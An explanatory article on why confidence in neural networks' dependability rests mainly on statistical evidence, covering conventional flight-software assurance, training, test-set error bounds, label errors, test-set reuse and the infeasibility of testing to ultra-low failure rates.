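# Why confidence in neural network dependability rests on statistical arguments about training sets and network structure

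## How conventional software is assured, and what changes when the software is learned

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights, which a computer sets from examples. Such networks detect pedestrians for driver-assistance systems, mark suspicious regions on medical scans and, in one early aviation project, recommend cruising altitudes to pilots. Nobody decides what any single weight is for. An engineer judging whether a network is safe to rely on therefore cannot read the design and check the program against it, as she would with ordinary software. Most of her evidence is statistical: the network's results on sampled data, plus theorems and rules of thumb that relate the amount of training data and the size of the network to its likely results on new data. How much confidence such evidence justifies is a question for the older discipline of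 dependable systems engineering.

### Failure, dependability, assurance

That discipline uses several everyday words in a narrow sense. In the standard terminology, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, set out, a failure occurs when a system departs from the behaviour that its specification states or its users expect. The cause of a failure is a fault, such as a broken part or a design mistake. A fault may first produce an error, meaning an incorrect value somewhere inside the system, and a well-built system can sometimes correct the error before anything fails. (Machine-learning researchers use "error" differently, for any gap between a network's output and the right answer.)

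Dependability is the degree to which people have good reason to rely on a system, and it covers reliability, safety and security. Assurance is the work of justifying, with evidence and argument, the claim that a system will fail no more often than a stated limit, such as once in a million uses. Halving a network's error rate is progress, but as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, it is not assurance until someone can defend such a limit. An assurance case is the document that sets out the claims, the evidence and the argument connecting them.

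Certification is a formal decision by a public authority or an accredited body that the evidence meets its rules. In the 1990s, Lloyd's Register, a British company that has certified ships since the eighteenth century, sold assurance and certification as separate services. According to *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems* (Paven, 1996), an assurance job assessed whether a system suited a particular use, and only a certification job could lead to a certificate.

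### From hazard to tested code

A much simplified, invented example is a flight software function that warns the crew when an engine runs too hot. Assurance starts from the hazard, a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm, which here is a turbine overheating without the crew knowing. Analysts look for hazards partly by using guide words to ask what would happen if an output were late, wrong or absent. A late warning could be as bad as none, so the requirement is that the crew receives a warning within one second when exhaust temperature exceeds 900°C.

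The requirement describes a change in the world outside the computer and doesn't specify how the software should bring it about. It also rests on assumptions about that world, such as that the temperature sensor is still accurate at 900°C. Bloomfield and Rushby think that writing down these assumptions is often the hardest and most fault-prone part of the job.

Next the designers turn the requirement into a specification: the program must read the sensor ten times a second, ignore any reading that the sensor marks as invalid, and compare the rest with the limit. A programmer writes the code, including a line such as "if the reading is valid and the temperature is above the limit, raise the warning". A colleague reviews that line against the specification. Testers then use the requirement to write tests with readings of 899°C and 901°C and with an invalid reading, and they record which requirement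 each test belongs to. Anyone can now trace the steps between the hazard and the line of code in either direction.

For civil aircraft, this discipline is set out in DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* reports that both the US Federal Aviation Administration and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency accept it as the means of compliance for airborne software. The standard grades software by the worst consequence of its failure and requires more work at each higher grade. One requirement is structural coverage, a check on how much of the code the tests exercised. At the lowest grade where coverage applies, the tests must execute every statement. At the next grade, they must also take every decision both ways. At the top grade, they must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome on its own. For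 the line about the valid reading and the limit, that takes three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the reading valid, and one with only the temperature above the limit.

Testers write their tests from the requirements and measure code coverage afterwards. The order matters because any code that the tests never ran then indicates a missing test, a missing requirement, or unintended behaviour in the program.

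Bloomfield and Rushby divide the checking of a finished design into three tasks. Intent means showing that the specification is correct and complete with respect to the requirements. Correctness means showing that the implementation is correct and complete with respect to the specification. Innocuity means showing that any part of the program that no requirement calls for does no unacceptable harm. For example, a programmer who needs one function from a mathematics library may include the whole library, and the unused parts must then be shown to be acceptable.

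Engineers do all this work because tests alone cannot confirm failure rates as low as those in question, about one per billion flight hours for catastrophic failures of an airliner. They examine the design for grounds to believe that it has few or no faults, and a feasible amount of testing then adds to that confidence. Every step is fallible, and Bloomfield and Rushby themselves say that hazard analysis is not an exact science, but every step also depends on people understanding why the program does what it does.

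### How a network gets its weights

Suppose no sensor survives at the hottest point of an engine, and the engineers want to estimate the temperature there from shaft speed and fuel flow. *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications*, by Nabney, Paven and colleagues, uses a marine engine to compare two ways of doing a task like this. The conventional developer works out the physical processes, writes them as equations and programs them, in principle without using a real engine. The other way is to record data from a running engine and adjust a general-purpose model until it reproduces the relationships in the data.

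A very small network for the job might have two inputs, speed *s* and fuel flow *f*, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It computes two intermediate values, the "hidden units", and combines them into an estimate *y* of the temperature on a similar scale:

h₁ = max(0, 0.5*s* + 0.3*f* − 0.1)

h₂ = max(0, −0.4*s* + 0.8*f* + 0.1)

*y* = 0.6h₁ + 0.5h₂ + 0.1

The nine constants are the weights, and they start out random. Suppose the first record in the data has speed 0.8, fuel flow 0.5 and a measured temperature of 0.60. The network computes h₁ = 0.45 and h₂ = 0.18, and so *y* = 0.46, which is too low. Training changes every weight a little in the direction that shrinks the squared difference between 0.46 and 0.60. For the weight 0.6 in the last line, the slope of that squared difference is 2 × (0.46 − 0.60) × 0.45 = −0.126. The training program subtracts a fixed fraction of the slope, say a tenth,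 so 0.6 becomes 0.6126. It adjusts the other eight weights in the same way, which raises the estimate for this record to about 0.53. It then does the same for the other records and goes through the whole set thousands of times. Large networks have millions or billions of weights but are trained by the same kind of procedure.

The result of training depends on the network's starting weights. Most training algorithms settle in a local minimum near the starting point, a set of weights that no small change would improve, though a better set may exist elsewhere. Nabney and colleagues therefore advise training several times from different random starting weights, and want developers to record the random seeds so that an assessor can repeat the result. After training, the weights usually stay fixed, so the network gives the same output for the same input every time, just as the hand-written warning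 function does. Its performance on inputs that nobody has tried is still uncertain.

Engineers split their records into three parts before training. They use the first, the training set, to set the network's weights. A flexible network can fit even the noise in this set, such as the errors of one bad thermometer, and then do poorly on new records, which statisticians call overfitting. The engineers therefore compare candidate networks (two hidden units or twenty, long training or short) on the second part, the validation set. This use of "validation" is unrelated to the validation of requirements. The chosen network's validation score probably overstates its performance, because the engineers chose the network for that score. They therefore use the third part, the held-out test set, only to estimate the final network's error rate.

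### Where the chain breaks

No sentence in any requirement accounts for the number 0.6126. Nor could one: swap the two hidden units, along with their weights, and the list of constants changes while the function stays exactly as it was. If the network gives good estimates near 900°C, it does so through all nine weights at once. Bezzecchi and colleagues list this loss of traceability among the main obstacles to certifying learned components in aircraft, next to a second problem, that structural coverage stops meaning anything. Every input exercises all the units to some degree, and a single test can reach 100 per cent. The nine-weight network shows why. The program that runs it is a short loop of multiplications and additions with one comparison, the max. An input of speed 0.8 and fuel flow 0.1 makes h₁ positive and sets h₂ to zero, so it takes the comparison both ways, and every statement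 has run. The tester has complete coverage and has learned nothing about hot engines. (Researchers have since devised coverage measures meant for networks.)

The component as a whole still has a stated requirement, for example that the estimate be accurate to within 20 degrees. The records of speed, fuel flow and temperature are the only more detailed statement of what the network should do, and in that sense they are part of its specification. The network is also produced from these records. Nabney and colleagues compare the training software to a compiler, which turns a programmer's text into machine code, and the finished weights to the machine code. They conclude that the data become part of the "program" and need the same control as any other project document.

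In conventional software, the requirement and the code describe the same behaviour separately, and reviewers find faults where the two disagree. A learned system is built from the data that specify it, so if the engine data contain no records from high altitude, the specification and the product share that gap, and comparing them will not reveal it. All three of Bloomfield and Rushby's tasks become harder. Establishing intent now means judging whether a set of examples represents the requirement, and Nabney and colleagues found few objective tests for this. Correctness can be checked at the recorded points but only inferred elsewhere. Innocuity is harder to show because, strictly speaking, the entire set of weights is content with no requirement behind it.

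Some of the old methods still work. The program that trains and runs a network is small and conventional, and engineers can review it in the usual way. Hazard analysis of the aircraft or ship changes little. Only the weights are hard to assure, but they are the one part specific to the application.

### Two meanings of "structure"

Network structure usually means what the designer fixes before training: the layers, the units, the connections and the resulting number of weights. A statistical argument can use the number of weights without considering their values. For example, *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems* (Fischer, 1997) repeats a rule of thumb that a network for sorting inputs into classes needs at least W/ε training examples, where W is the number of weights and ε is the tolerable error rate. With nine weights and a tolerable error rate of 5 per cent, the minimum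 is 180 examples.

People also use "structure" to mean the trained network's actual values and how they work together. These support a different kind of argument. With speed and fuel flow between 0 and 1, h₁ in the untrained example cannot exceed 0.5 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.7, and h₂ cannot exceed 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. So *y* cannot exceed 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 0.97 for any permitted input, tested or not. If the warning threshold were 0.98, we could tell from this calculation, without running the network, that it can never trigger a warning.

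Statistical assurance is confidence inferred from behaviour on sampled inputs, and it holds only for the distribution the sample represents. Structural assurance is confidence that comes from knowing how a component works, through review, analysis or proof, and it extends to untested inputs. Conventional flight software has a good deal of both. Arguments based on a neural network's number of weights and training examples are statistical, though they may sound structural.

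According to a widely held view, confidence in the dependability of neural networks rests almost entirely on statistical arguments about training sets and network structure, meaning size. Kaindl and Kramer (2020), in *Towards Probability-based Safety Verification of Systems with Components from Machine Learning*, hold that networks built by induction from examples will always retain some errors, and that verifying the internals of a deep network is extremely hard. Bloomfield and Rushby judge that conventional assurance needs a degree of understanding that is currently infeasible for machine learning, because developers arrive at a network's behaviour by experiment and its workings are opaque. The view can be read as a description of current practice or as the stronger thesis that no other basis for confidence is possible. The evidence for the two readings differs considerably, and people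 were already arguing about the stronger one in the 1990s.

### Aston, Lloyd's Register and the York criteria

Lloyd's Register expected neural networks to appear in safety-related products and had no method for assessing them, so it commissioned a three-year project from Aston University. Reporting the first results, Nabney and colleagues wrote that because people find weights much harder to interpret than source code, the assessment of such systems is "necessarily statistical in nature". They thought this might even be an advantage, because safety cases (assurance cases about safety) already use probabilities of failure. The difficulty of reading weights is a good reason to start with statistics, but it does not show that no analysis of them could succeed.

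Nabney and colleagues wanted evidence of both a controlled, documented development process and tests showing that the finished network met its specification. They tried the resulting guidelines on two real projects. The first was Questar, a medical product that tracked sleep and wakefulness from brain recordings and did in ten seconds what took a clinician about an hour. Its developers had tested it on 7,200 samples, which the assessors commended. But the developers had set the performance targets only at the end of the project, and nobody knew how a different make of recorder would affect the results. Questar also tended to classify unfamiliar data as "wakefulness" without flagging it. The second project was an early-stage network for engine management, whose developers had assumed a particular form of noise in the data without checking it. Nabney and colleagues concluded that careful development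 and proper testing should allow checks about as effective as those on conventional software, where formal proof is generally impractical too.

Fischer, in a thesis for the same project, went on to the number that a safety case needs. His method uses error bars, the range of likely true values around each output. For every input *x* they give a probability that the true value *t* lies beyond a danger boundary. Weight this by p(*x*), the density of inputs, add up over all inputs, and the result is a probability of failure:

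P(failure) = ∫ P(*t* beyond the boundary | *x*) p(*x*) d*x*

An assessor could then compare the figure with the safety integrity levels in the draft international standard, the strictest of which allowed between one failure in 10,000 demands and one in 100,000. Fischer thought the figure was better founded than the usual estimates for traditional software. That depends on the error bars being right and on p(*x*) matching the inputs met in service. The project's own case study gives reason to doubt the error bars, because Questar's were unreliable on new data. Fischer left testing his calculation on an industrial example to future work.

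A few years later, Kurd and Kelly, two computer scientists at the University of York, rejected this way of arguing in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*. Their starting point was a British defence standard under which a safety case draws on analysis as well as tests. They objected that the Aston work, despite its error bars and validation, still treated the network as a black box. They argued that high performance on a test set was not a safety argument, and that this was why networks in safety-related settings had remained confined to giving advice.

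They proposed four criteria. The network's function must match the intended one, or a safe part of it. Its behaviour must be predictable and repeatable, including while it learns. It must tolerate faulty inputs, though some applications might not need this. It must also never produce a hazardous output, which a monitor or a fixed limit on the output might prevent. To show that the function matched the intended one, they wanted arguments based on analysing the network's individual units and weights, and considered varying the inputs and observing the outputs insufficient.

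Kurd and Kelly's paper did not present a network that met the criteria or give the detailed arguments for meeting them. They expected that designers would have to build networks differently, for instance from modules whose parameters have a describable meaning, or with learning switched off after deployment. They worried that such constraints might reduce the performance that made the networks attractive.

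## What a held-out test set can and cannot show

Kurd and Kelly denied that a high test score amounts to a safety argument, but for most trained networks a test score is the main evidence available. Under the right conditions, it supports an exact guarantee about the error rate in use. This guarantee follows from elementary probability and would hold for any component, learned or not.

### Why a good training score proves little

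The extreme case of overfitting is a program that stores every training example with its label, returns the stored label when an input matches, and otherwise guesses. Neural networks can come close to this. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) checked their own experiments by training networks directly on the test examples. On two image benchmarks (public datasets for comparing methods), every network scored 100 per cent. Networks can even fit randomly assigned labels. A network with a perfect training score can therefore have any error rate on new inputs.

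Unlike training examples, held-out examples have no influence on the weights. If the network does well on them, it has, luck aside, learned something that also holds for other inputs from the same source. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) describes the test as a game between a learner and a verifier. The learner must commit to a classifier without knowing the test examples, and the verifier then evaluates it on them.

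### From a count of errors to an upper limit

The operational profile is the probability distribution of the inputs that a component meets in use. Write O(*x*) for the probability of input *x*, N(*x*) for the network's answer and f(*x*) for the right answer. The network's true error rate is then

*p* = Σ O(*x*) × [1 if N(*x*) ≠ f(*x*), otherwise 0]

with the sum running over all possible inputs. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, equate this sum with the probability of failure per demand in IEC 61508, an international safety standard. That holds if every wrong answer counts as a failure.

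Nobody can compute the sum, because nobody knows the right answer for every input. Testers instead draw *n* inputs independently from the profile and count the errors, *k*. Each draw is like tossing a biased coin that lands on "error" with probability *p*. Any one sequence with *k* errors and *n* − *k* right answers has probability *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, and there are C(*n*, *k*) = *n*!/(*k*!(*n* − *k*)!) such sequences, so

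P(*k* errors) = C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

This is the binomial distribution. Suppose a network makes 10 errors in 10,000 tests. If its true error rate were 0.2 per cent, a test of this size would produce 20 errors on average, and the chance of seeing 10 or fewer would be about 1 per cent. At a true rate of 0.17 per cent that chance is about 5 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent it is more than half. Now rule out every rate at which so few errors would have had a chance below some small α, say 5 per cent. The highest rate left is the upper confidence limit *U*, which solves

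Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(*n*, *j*) *U*ʲ(1 − *U*)ⁿ⁻ʲ = α

Statisticians call this the exact limit, or the Clopper-Pearson limit after the two men who published it in 1934. Here it is 0.17 per cent. *U* is below the true rate only when the count is so low that the chance of a count that low or lower is less than α. Over many repetitions of the test, the limit will therefore be too low at most one time in twenty.

A simpler formula, Hoeffding's, needs only a pocket calculator:

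*p* ≤ *k*/*n* + √(ln(1/α) / 2*n*)

For the same test it gives 0.0010 + 0.0122, or about 1.3 per cent, which is nearly eight times the exact limit. Hoeffding's second term has to cover every possible error rate, including 50 per cent, where chance moves the count around most. In 10,000 tests the standard deviation of the count is 50 errors at a true rate of 50 per cent but only about 3 errors at 0.1 per cent. For bad classifiers the difference hardly matters. Langford's example has 38 errors in 100 tests, and his two-sided 90 per cent intervals are 26 to 50 per cent by the simple formula and 30 to 47 per cent by the exact method. For the low error rates that safety requires, it matters a great deal:

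| Errors in 10,000 tests | Exact 95% limit | Hoeffding 95% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 1.22% |
| 1 | 0.05% | 1.23% |
| 10 | 0.17% | 1.32% |
| 100 | 1.18% | 2.22% |

Langford also warns against the common habit of using the observed error rate plus two standard deviations as an upper bound on the true error rate. If the network makes no errors in testing, the estimated standard deviation is zero, so the bound is also zero, even after only five tests.

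With no errors the exact equation shrinks to (1 − *U*)ⁿ = α. Since (1 − *p*)ⁿ is never more than e⁻ᵖⁿ, the number of error-free tests that suffices to support a limit *p* is

*n* = ln(1/α) / *p*

At 95 per cent confidence, ln(1/α) is about 3, so claiming an error rate of at most one in a thousand requires about 3,000 tests without an error. If one error turns up, the same claim requires about 4,700 tests. A limit ten times lower requires ten times as many tests, but raising the confidence from 95 to 99.9 per cent only increases the number of error-free tests from about 3,000 to 6,900.

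*Method and apparatus for randomized verification of neural nets* (Zakrzewski, 2004), a patent application for Simmonds Precision Products, proposed this zero-failure rule for networks in aircraft, for example in fuel gauges. For a failure probability of one in a million, with α also set at one in a million, the rule requires 14 million tests, compared with nearly 7 trillion under a general Hoeffding-type bound. The targets for the most critical aircraft functions are a thousand times stricter. Millions of tests were realistic because a computer could calculate the right answer for each input from a reference model. A pedestrian detector has no such model, so a person usually has to label every test image.

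### What the limit leaves open

Zakrzewski explains that "95 per cent confidence" in a limit on the error rate means that, if the true rate were above the limit, a result this good would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of occurring. This is a weaker claim than a 95 per cent probability that the true rate is below the limit. To give a probability for the rate itself, an engineer has to state what she believed before the test. If she thought every rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely, then after *n* tests without failure the probability of failure on the next input is 1/(*n* + 2), or one in 3,002 after 3,000 tests. Zakrzewski considers this a very conservative starting belief, since it makes an error rate of 95 per cent as likely as one of 5 per cent. He also warns that analysts can get almost any answer they like by choosing the starting belief.

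The error rate is also an average over inputs. A network with fixed weights always gives the same answer to the same input, so the only randomness is in which input it receives. A limit of 0.17 per cent on the error rate therefore doesn't apply to the particular scan a doctor is reading.

The average also need not hold for any particular group. Suppose people in wheelchairs make up 0.1 per cent of a pedestrian detector's inputs, and the network misses all of them but gets everything else right. Its true error rate is 0.1 per cent, and a test on 10,000 random inputs will show about 10 errors. The resulting limit on the overall error rate is 0.17 per cent, the same as for a network whose errors are spread evenly across groups. A group with share *s* of the inputs and error rate *q* adds *s* × *q* to the overall error rate, so if the overall rate is at most *p*, *q* is at most *p*/*s*. With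 *p* at 0.17 per cent and *s* at 0.1 per cent, that ceiling is 170 per cent, so the test does not rule out any error rate for the group.

A tester who looked through the ten errors would probably notice the wheelchairs. A weakness is harder to notice when the test shows no errors for the group. If the test set contains ten people in wheelchairs and the network detects all ten, the exact 95 per cent upper confidence limit on the group's error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26 per cent. Lowering that limit to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 such people, all detected, and random sampling would supply that many only after about three million inputs. Collecting examples of the group deliberately and reporting its error rate separately takes much less work, but this is possible only for groups that somebody has thought of.

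All of these limits assume independent draws, which Langford calls the only unverifiable assumption in his treatment. Ten thousand consecutive frames from a car's camera are far from independent, because a network that misses a cyclist in one frame will probably miss him in the next. For such data, the effective *n* is closer to the number of separate journeys.

### Wrong labels

A test counts disagreements between the network and the labels. If some labels are wrong, even a perfect network will appear to make errors, so wrong labels limit how low an error rate the test can confirm.

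Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured this floor in ten widely used test sets. They first used a model to flag examples with implausible labels, without training it on the labels being checked. They then showed flagged examples to five online workers each, and counted a label as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. On average, the workers confirmed about half of the flagged errors. The share of wrong labels was 0.15 per cent in MNIST (handwritten digits), 0.54 per cent in CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object) and 5.83 per cent in ImageNet (photographs in a thousand categories). The average over the ten sets was at least 3.3 per cent.

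Even the lowest of these figures is a problem for assurance. MNIST has 10,000 test images, so 0.15 per cent is 15 wrong labels. A network that read every digit correctly would still be scored as making 15 errors, and the exact 95 per cent upper limit on its error rate would be 0.23 per cent. Improving the network could not bring the limit below that.

The audit's figures are minimums, because the workers saw only flagged examples. Experts who checked a random sample of ImageNet images the model had not flagged found fault with the labels of 16 per cent, and Northcutt and colleagues concluded that the total for ImageNet is closer to 20 per cent. But in more than half of the faults found in the unflagged images, two labels applied equally well, as with a photograph of two objects, so these are not mistakes in the ordinary sense.

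A network can also score below the floor by making the same mistakes as the people who labelled the data. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 networks on only the ImageNet images for which the workers had agreed on a different label. A large network called NASNet ranked first by the original labels and 29th by the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first. The rankings barely changed over the whole test set, so the label errors had little effect on comparisons between methods. In a safety argument, shared mistakes are more dangerous than label errors that make right answers look wrong, because the latter make the limit too high, which is at least cautious. If the labellers overlooked distant pedestrians in both the training and test images, a network that also overlooks them will be scored as correct. Developers often recheck the labels where the network disagreed,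 but this can't find mistakes that the network and the labellers share, so they also need to recheck a random sample of the labels where the network agreed.

### Using one test set many times

Suppose a team trains 30 networks, each with a true error rate of 0.1 per cent, and tests them all on the same 10,000 examples. If their mistakes are independent, the network with the fewest errors will typically make about 4. Its exact 95 per cent upper confidence limit is then 0.09 per cent, below its true error rate. The team can correct for this by dividing α by the number of candidates, which raises the limit to 0.14 per cent. Even with a thousand candidates, the correction only raises the limit for 10 errors in 10,000 examples from 0.17 to 0.29 per cent.

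This correction works only if the team settled on all the candidates before running the first test. Usually developers look at one result before deciding what to try next, which can make the test score far more misleading. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) showed this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, using data that contained nothing to learn. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random numbers as attributes and a label chosen by coin toss, and put half of them in a holdout set. An analyst then kept only the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both halves, took the 500 strongest, and let them vote on the label. No method can beat 50 per cent on new data of this kind, but the analyst's classifier scored over 63 per cent on the holdout set. Each of the 500 attributes happened to agree slightly with the holdout labels,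 and the vote added up these chance agreements. If the holdout set had played no part in choosing the classifier, the margin of error on its 10,000 examples would have been about 1.2 percentage points by Hoeffding's formula.

According to *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021), the distortion after *i* evaluations on the same *N* test examples can grow in proportion to √(*i*/*N*) in the worst case. If the *i* models are chosen in advance, it grows only in proportion to √(ln *i*/*N*).

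Dwork and colleagues also devised a remedy, a program called Thresholdout that controls the analyst's access to the holdout set. The analyst submits a classifier, and the program compares its accuracy on the training and holdout sets. If the two figures are close, it returns the training figure, so the analyst learns almost nothing about the holdout examples. If they differ, it returns the holdout figure with some random noise added, and after a set number of such mismatches it stops answering. In the coin-toss experiment, this prevented the false accuracy of 63 per cent. But that experiment counted figures within 4 percentage points as close, a tolerance that can separate a useful classifier from a useless one but is far too coarse to support a claim of one error in a thousand.

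An earlier paper on the same theory, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), cited Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, as clear evidence that developers fool themselves like this in practice. Kaggle splits each test set in two. Contestants see their score on the public part after every submission, while the private part decides the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores across 120 competitions and found little sign of overfitting to the public part. Even among the best submissions, the effect was typically below one percentage point of accuracy. Most of the exceptions had another explanation. In one competition, the test set held about 4,000 recordings of brain activity, but they came from only seven people and the organisers had not split the recordings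 at random. In another, the private part had just 100 examples.

Fregonara and colleagues trained 36,000 networks to measure how much choosing a network by its test score inflates that score. In each run they trained 30 networks with different settings, such as how large a step training takes, and picked the best one twice, once by its score on a validation set and once by its score on the test set. On CIFAR-10 the second method inflated the test score by only 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points, and it made no difference in almost half the runs. On two smaller datasets the inflation was between 0.7 and 1.6 points. The ranking of network designs hardly changed, and they want researchers to feel free to tune on the test set as long as they say so. They add that their search chose settings at random, without using earlier results, and that they did not measure how much inflation builds up when many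 groups share a test set for years.

These results are more useful for comparing two methods than for assurance, which depends on the measured error rate itself. An inflation of one percentage point is nearly six times the 0.17 per cent limit in the example above. The distortion would probably be smaller at such low error rates, because the number of errors varies less by chance, but neither study tested networks that accurate against such a strict claim. *The Benchmark Lottery* also cites proofs that a test set with many classes is much harder to overfit, but a detector that only decides between "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" has two.

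Test examples can also leak into the training set. If a share λ of the test examples also appears in the training data, and the network has memorised them, its measured error rate will on average be (1 − λ) times the true one. If half the test set has leaked, for example, the measured rate will on average be half the true one. Exact copies are fairly easy to search for, but people still miss them. Northcutt and colleagues found duplicate images in Caltech-256, another standard image collection, that they had not seen reported before. Near-copies, such as two scans of the same patient or two frames from the same drive, are harder to find, and a random split can put one in the training set and the other in the test set. Developers can avoid many of these leaks by splitting the data by patient or by drive before they do anything else. Training data gathered from the web may also contain test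 examples, because many public test sets are on the web.

For a safety claim, someone other than the developers should keep the test set and run the test once. If the network fails, the developers should study the failures, add them to the training data and try again. The next claim then needs a new test set, because the old one has become training data.

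## Showing that failures are very rare

Many teams can run the 3,000 or so error-free tests needed to support a limit of one failure in a thousand. Airliners and driverless cars need limits many thousands of times lower, which would take impractically long to show by testing alone. This is true of all software, whether people wrote it or trained it.

### Where one in a billion comes from

A failure of an airliner is catastrophic if it prevents the aircraft from flying on and landing safely. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that such a failure must be so unlikely that nobody expects it to happen even once in the combined life of all aircraft of one type. The aircraft of a modern type make a total of between 100 million and a billion flights, which last about 90 minutes on average. A billion flights amount to 1.5 billion hours in the air, so the rate must be no higher than about one failure per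 billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Not every critical system has to be this reliable. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, gives the example of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station whose software-based reactor protection system was allowed at most one failure in a thousand demands. For some railway applications, however, people have mentioned 10⁻¹² failures per hour.

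There is no agreed safety target for driverless cars. The United States has a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles driven, and the public would probably not be satisfied with driverless cars that only matched this rate. Bloomfield and Rushby cite Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who said that even 320 deaths a year from driverless cars in Germany would be a disaster, although the country now has about 3,200 road deaths a year. They think a plausible target is 100 or even 1,000 times better than human drivers. At an average speed of 30 miles an hour, that is between 3 × 10⁻⁹ and 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ fatal accidents per hour, close to the figure for airliners.

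### More than a million years of testing

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, worked out how long a laboratory would need to confirm such rates. They took a system that may fail with probability 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. This is 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, ten times stricter than the airliner figure above. If the failure rate is constant, the average time to the first failure is

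10 / −ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 10¹⁰ hours

Running several copies at once shortens the wait in proportion:

| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

One failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below the limit, the laboratory would have to run the test three times as long and see no failures. Butler and Finelli add that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that a laboratory can rarely test more than ten copies. Relaxing the requirement to 10⁻⁹ per hour divides every time in the table by ten, but a test on 10,000 copies would still take 11 years.

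This calculation does not depend on how the software was made. Butler and Finelli wrote about conventional programs. Their result also covers programs with built-in redundancy, because they found no way to confirm by experiment that separately written versions fail independently.

Butler and Finelli found an exception for slow systems, because a system that receives few inputs needs few tests. A flight controller that reads its sensors ten times a second processes 360,000 inputs in ten hours, and its failure probability per input must be below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. If a system makes one decision a day, and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time to the first failure falls from over a million years to 16 months. At one decision a month, it falls to 16 days. They thought this would seldom help, because designers cannot slow a flight controller down and because a tester must also check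 whether each answer was right.

For a trained network, the second of these obstacles is now the larger one. If a small network takes a thousandth of a second per input, testers with 10,000 processors would need about 14 months to run the 3.6 × 10¹⁴ inputs that correspond to 10¹⁰ hours of flight. But they would also need that many realistic inputs, drawn from the operational profile, and the right answer to each. A simulator can supply both, though the resulting limit then holds only for the simulator's inputs. Littlewood notes that the aircraft and nuclear industries have long been able to simulate operation accurately, but a camera's view of a busy street is much harder to simulate than the readings of a pressure gauge.

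### Counting on repairs

Developers find and fix faults during testing, so a program's failure rate usually falls over time. Reliability-growth models fit a curve to this decline and extrapolate it to estimate the reliability of the latest version. If the extrapolation were sound, developers could claim a very low failure rate without testing that version for long.

Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. One of them, A1, failed on 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair, on 11 per cent after the second and on 0.08 per cent after the sixth. They fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the failure rate:

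ln(rate) = 0.24 − 1.415 × (number of repairs)

So each repair divides the failure rate by about four. If the trend continued, the rate would drop below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ after 23 repairs. But just before the 23rd repair, the program would fail only about once in 10¹⁴ inputs, so finding the fault to repair would take about 340,000 years at ten inputs a second. For the other five programs, finding the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Even for a system with one input per minute, tested a thousand times faster than real time, it would take between 19 and 66 years. These figures assume that the trend holds far beyond the data.

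Littlewood shows the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. After 6,380 seconds of testing, the estimated mean time to the next failure was 289 seconds. After 74,364 seconds, nearly twelve times as long, it was only 1,054 seconds. The faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first, so the remaining faults cause failures more rarely. In a large set of problem reports on IBM products, about a third of the faults were so rare that a user would encounter any given one about once in 5,000 years.

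He considers another objection even more serious for safety systems. A repair can introduce a new fault, and nothing in the program's history limits how bad that fault might be. Extrapolating the trend with a growth model assumes that the last repair did not introduce a serious fault. The cautious course is to treat the repaired program as new and count only the failure-free operation since the last repair. This rule is harsher on networks because retraining a network on its failures can change every weight, whereas a programmer who fixes a fault may change one line, and a reviewer can check what else that line affects.

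How much can anyone predict from a failure-free period alone? Littlewood took up this question with his colleague Strigini in a 1993 paper on what they called ultra-high dependability, and Bloomfield and Rushby draw on it for a simple rule: after *n* hours without failure, and with no other information, the chance of another *n* hours without failure is about 50 per cent. One way to get this is to start by treating all failure rates λ as equally likely. The chance of surviving *n* hours at rate λ is e^(−λ*n*), so the chance of surviving *t* more hours is

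∫ e^(−λ(*n* + *t*)) dλ / ∫ e^(−λ*n*) dλ = *n* / (*n* + *t*)

This probability is one half when *t* = *n*, and one in eleven, or about 9 per cent, when *t* = 10*n*. An even chance of a billion hours without failure would therefore require a billion hours of testing, which would take about 115,000 years on one copy.

### What driverless fleets have shown

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the zero-failure rule to driving. With a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, an automated car would have to drive

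3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a fatality to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it was no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years. The human rate has changed little since. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it between 1.1 and 1.4 fatal crashes per 100 million miles since 2014, which gives between 214 and 272 million miles.

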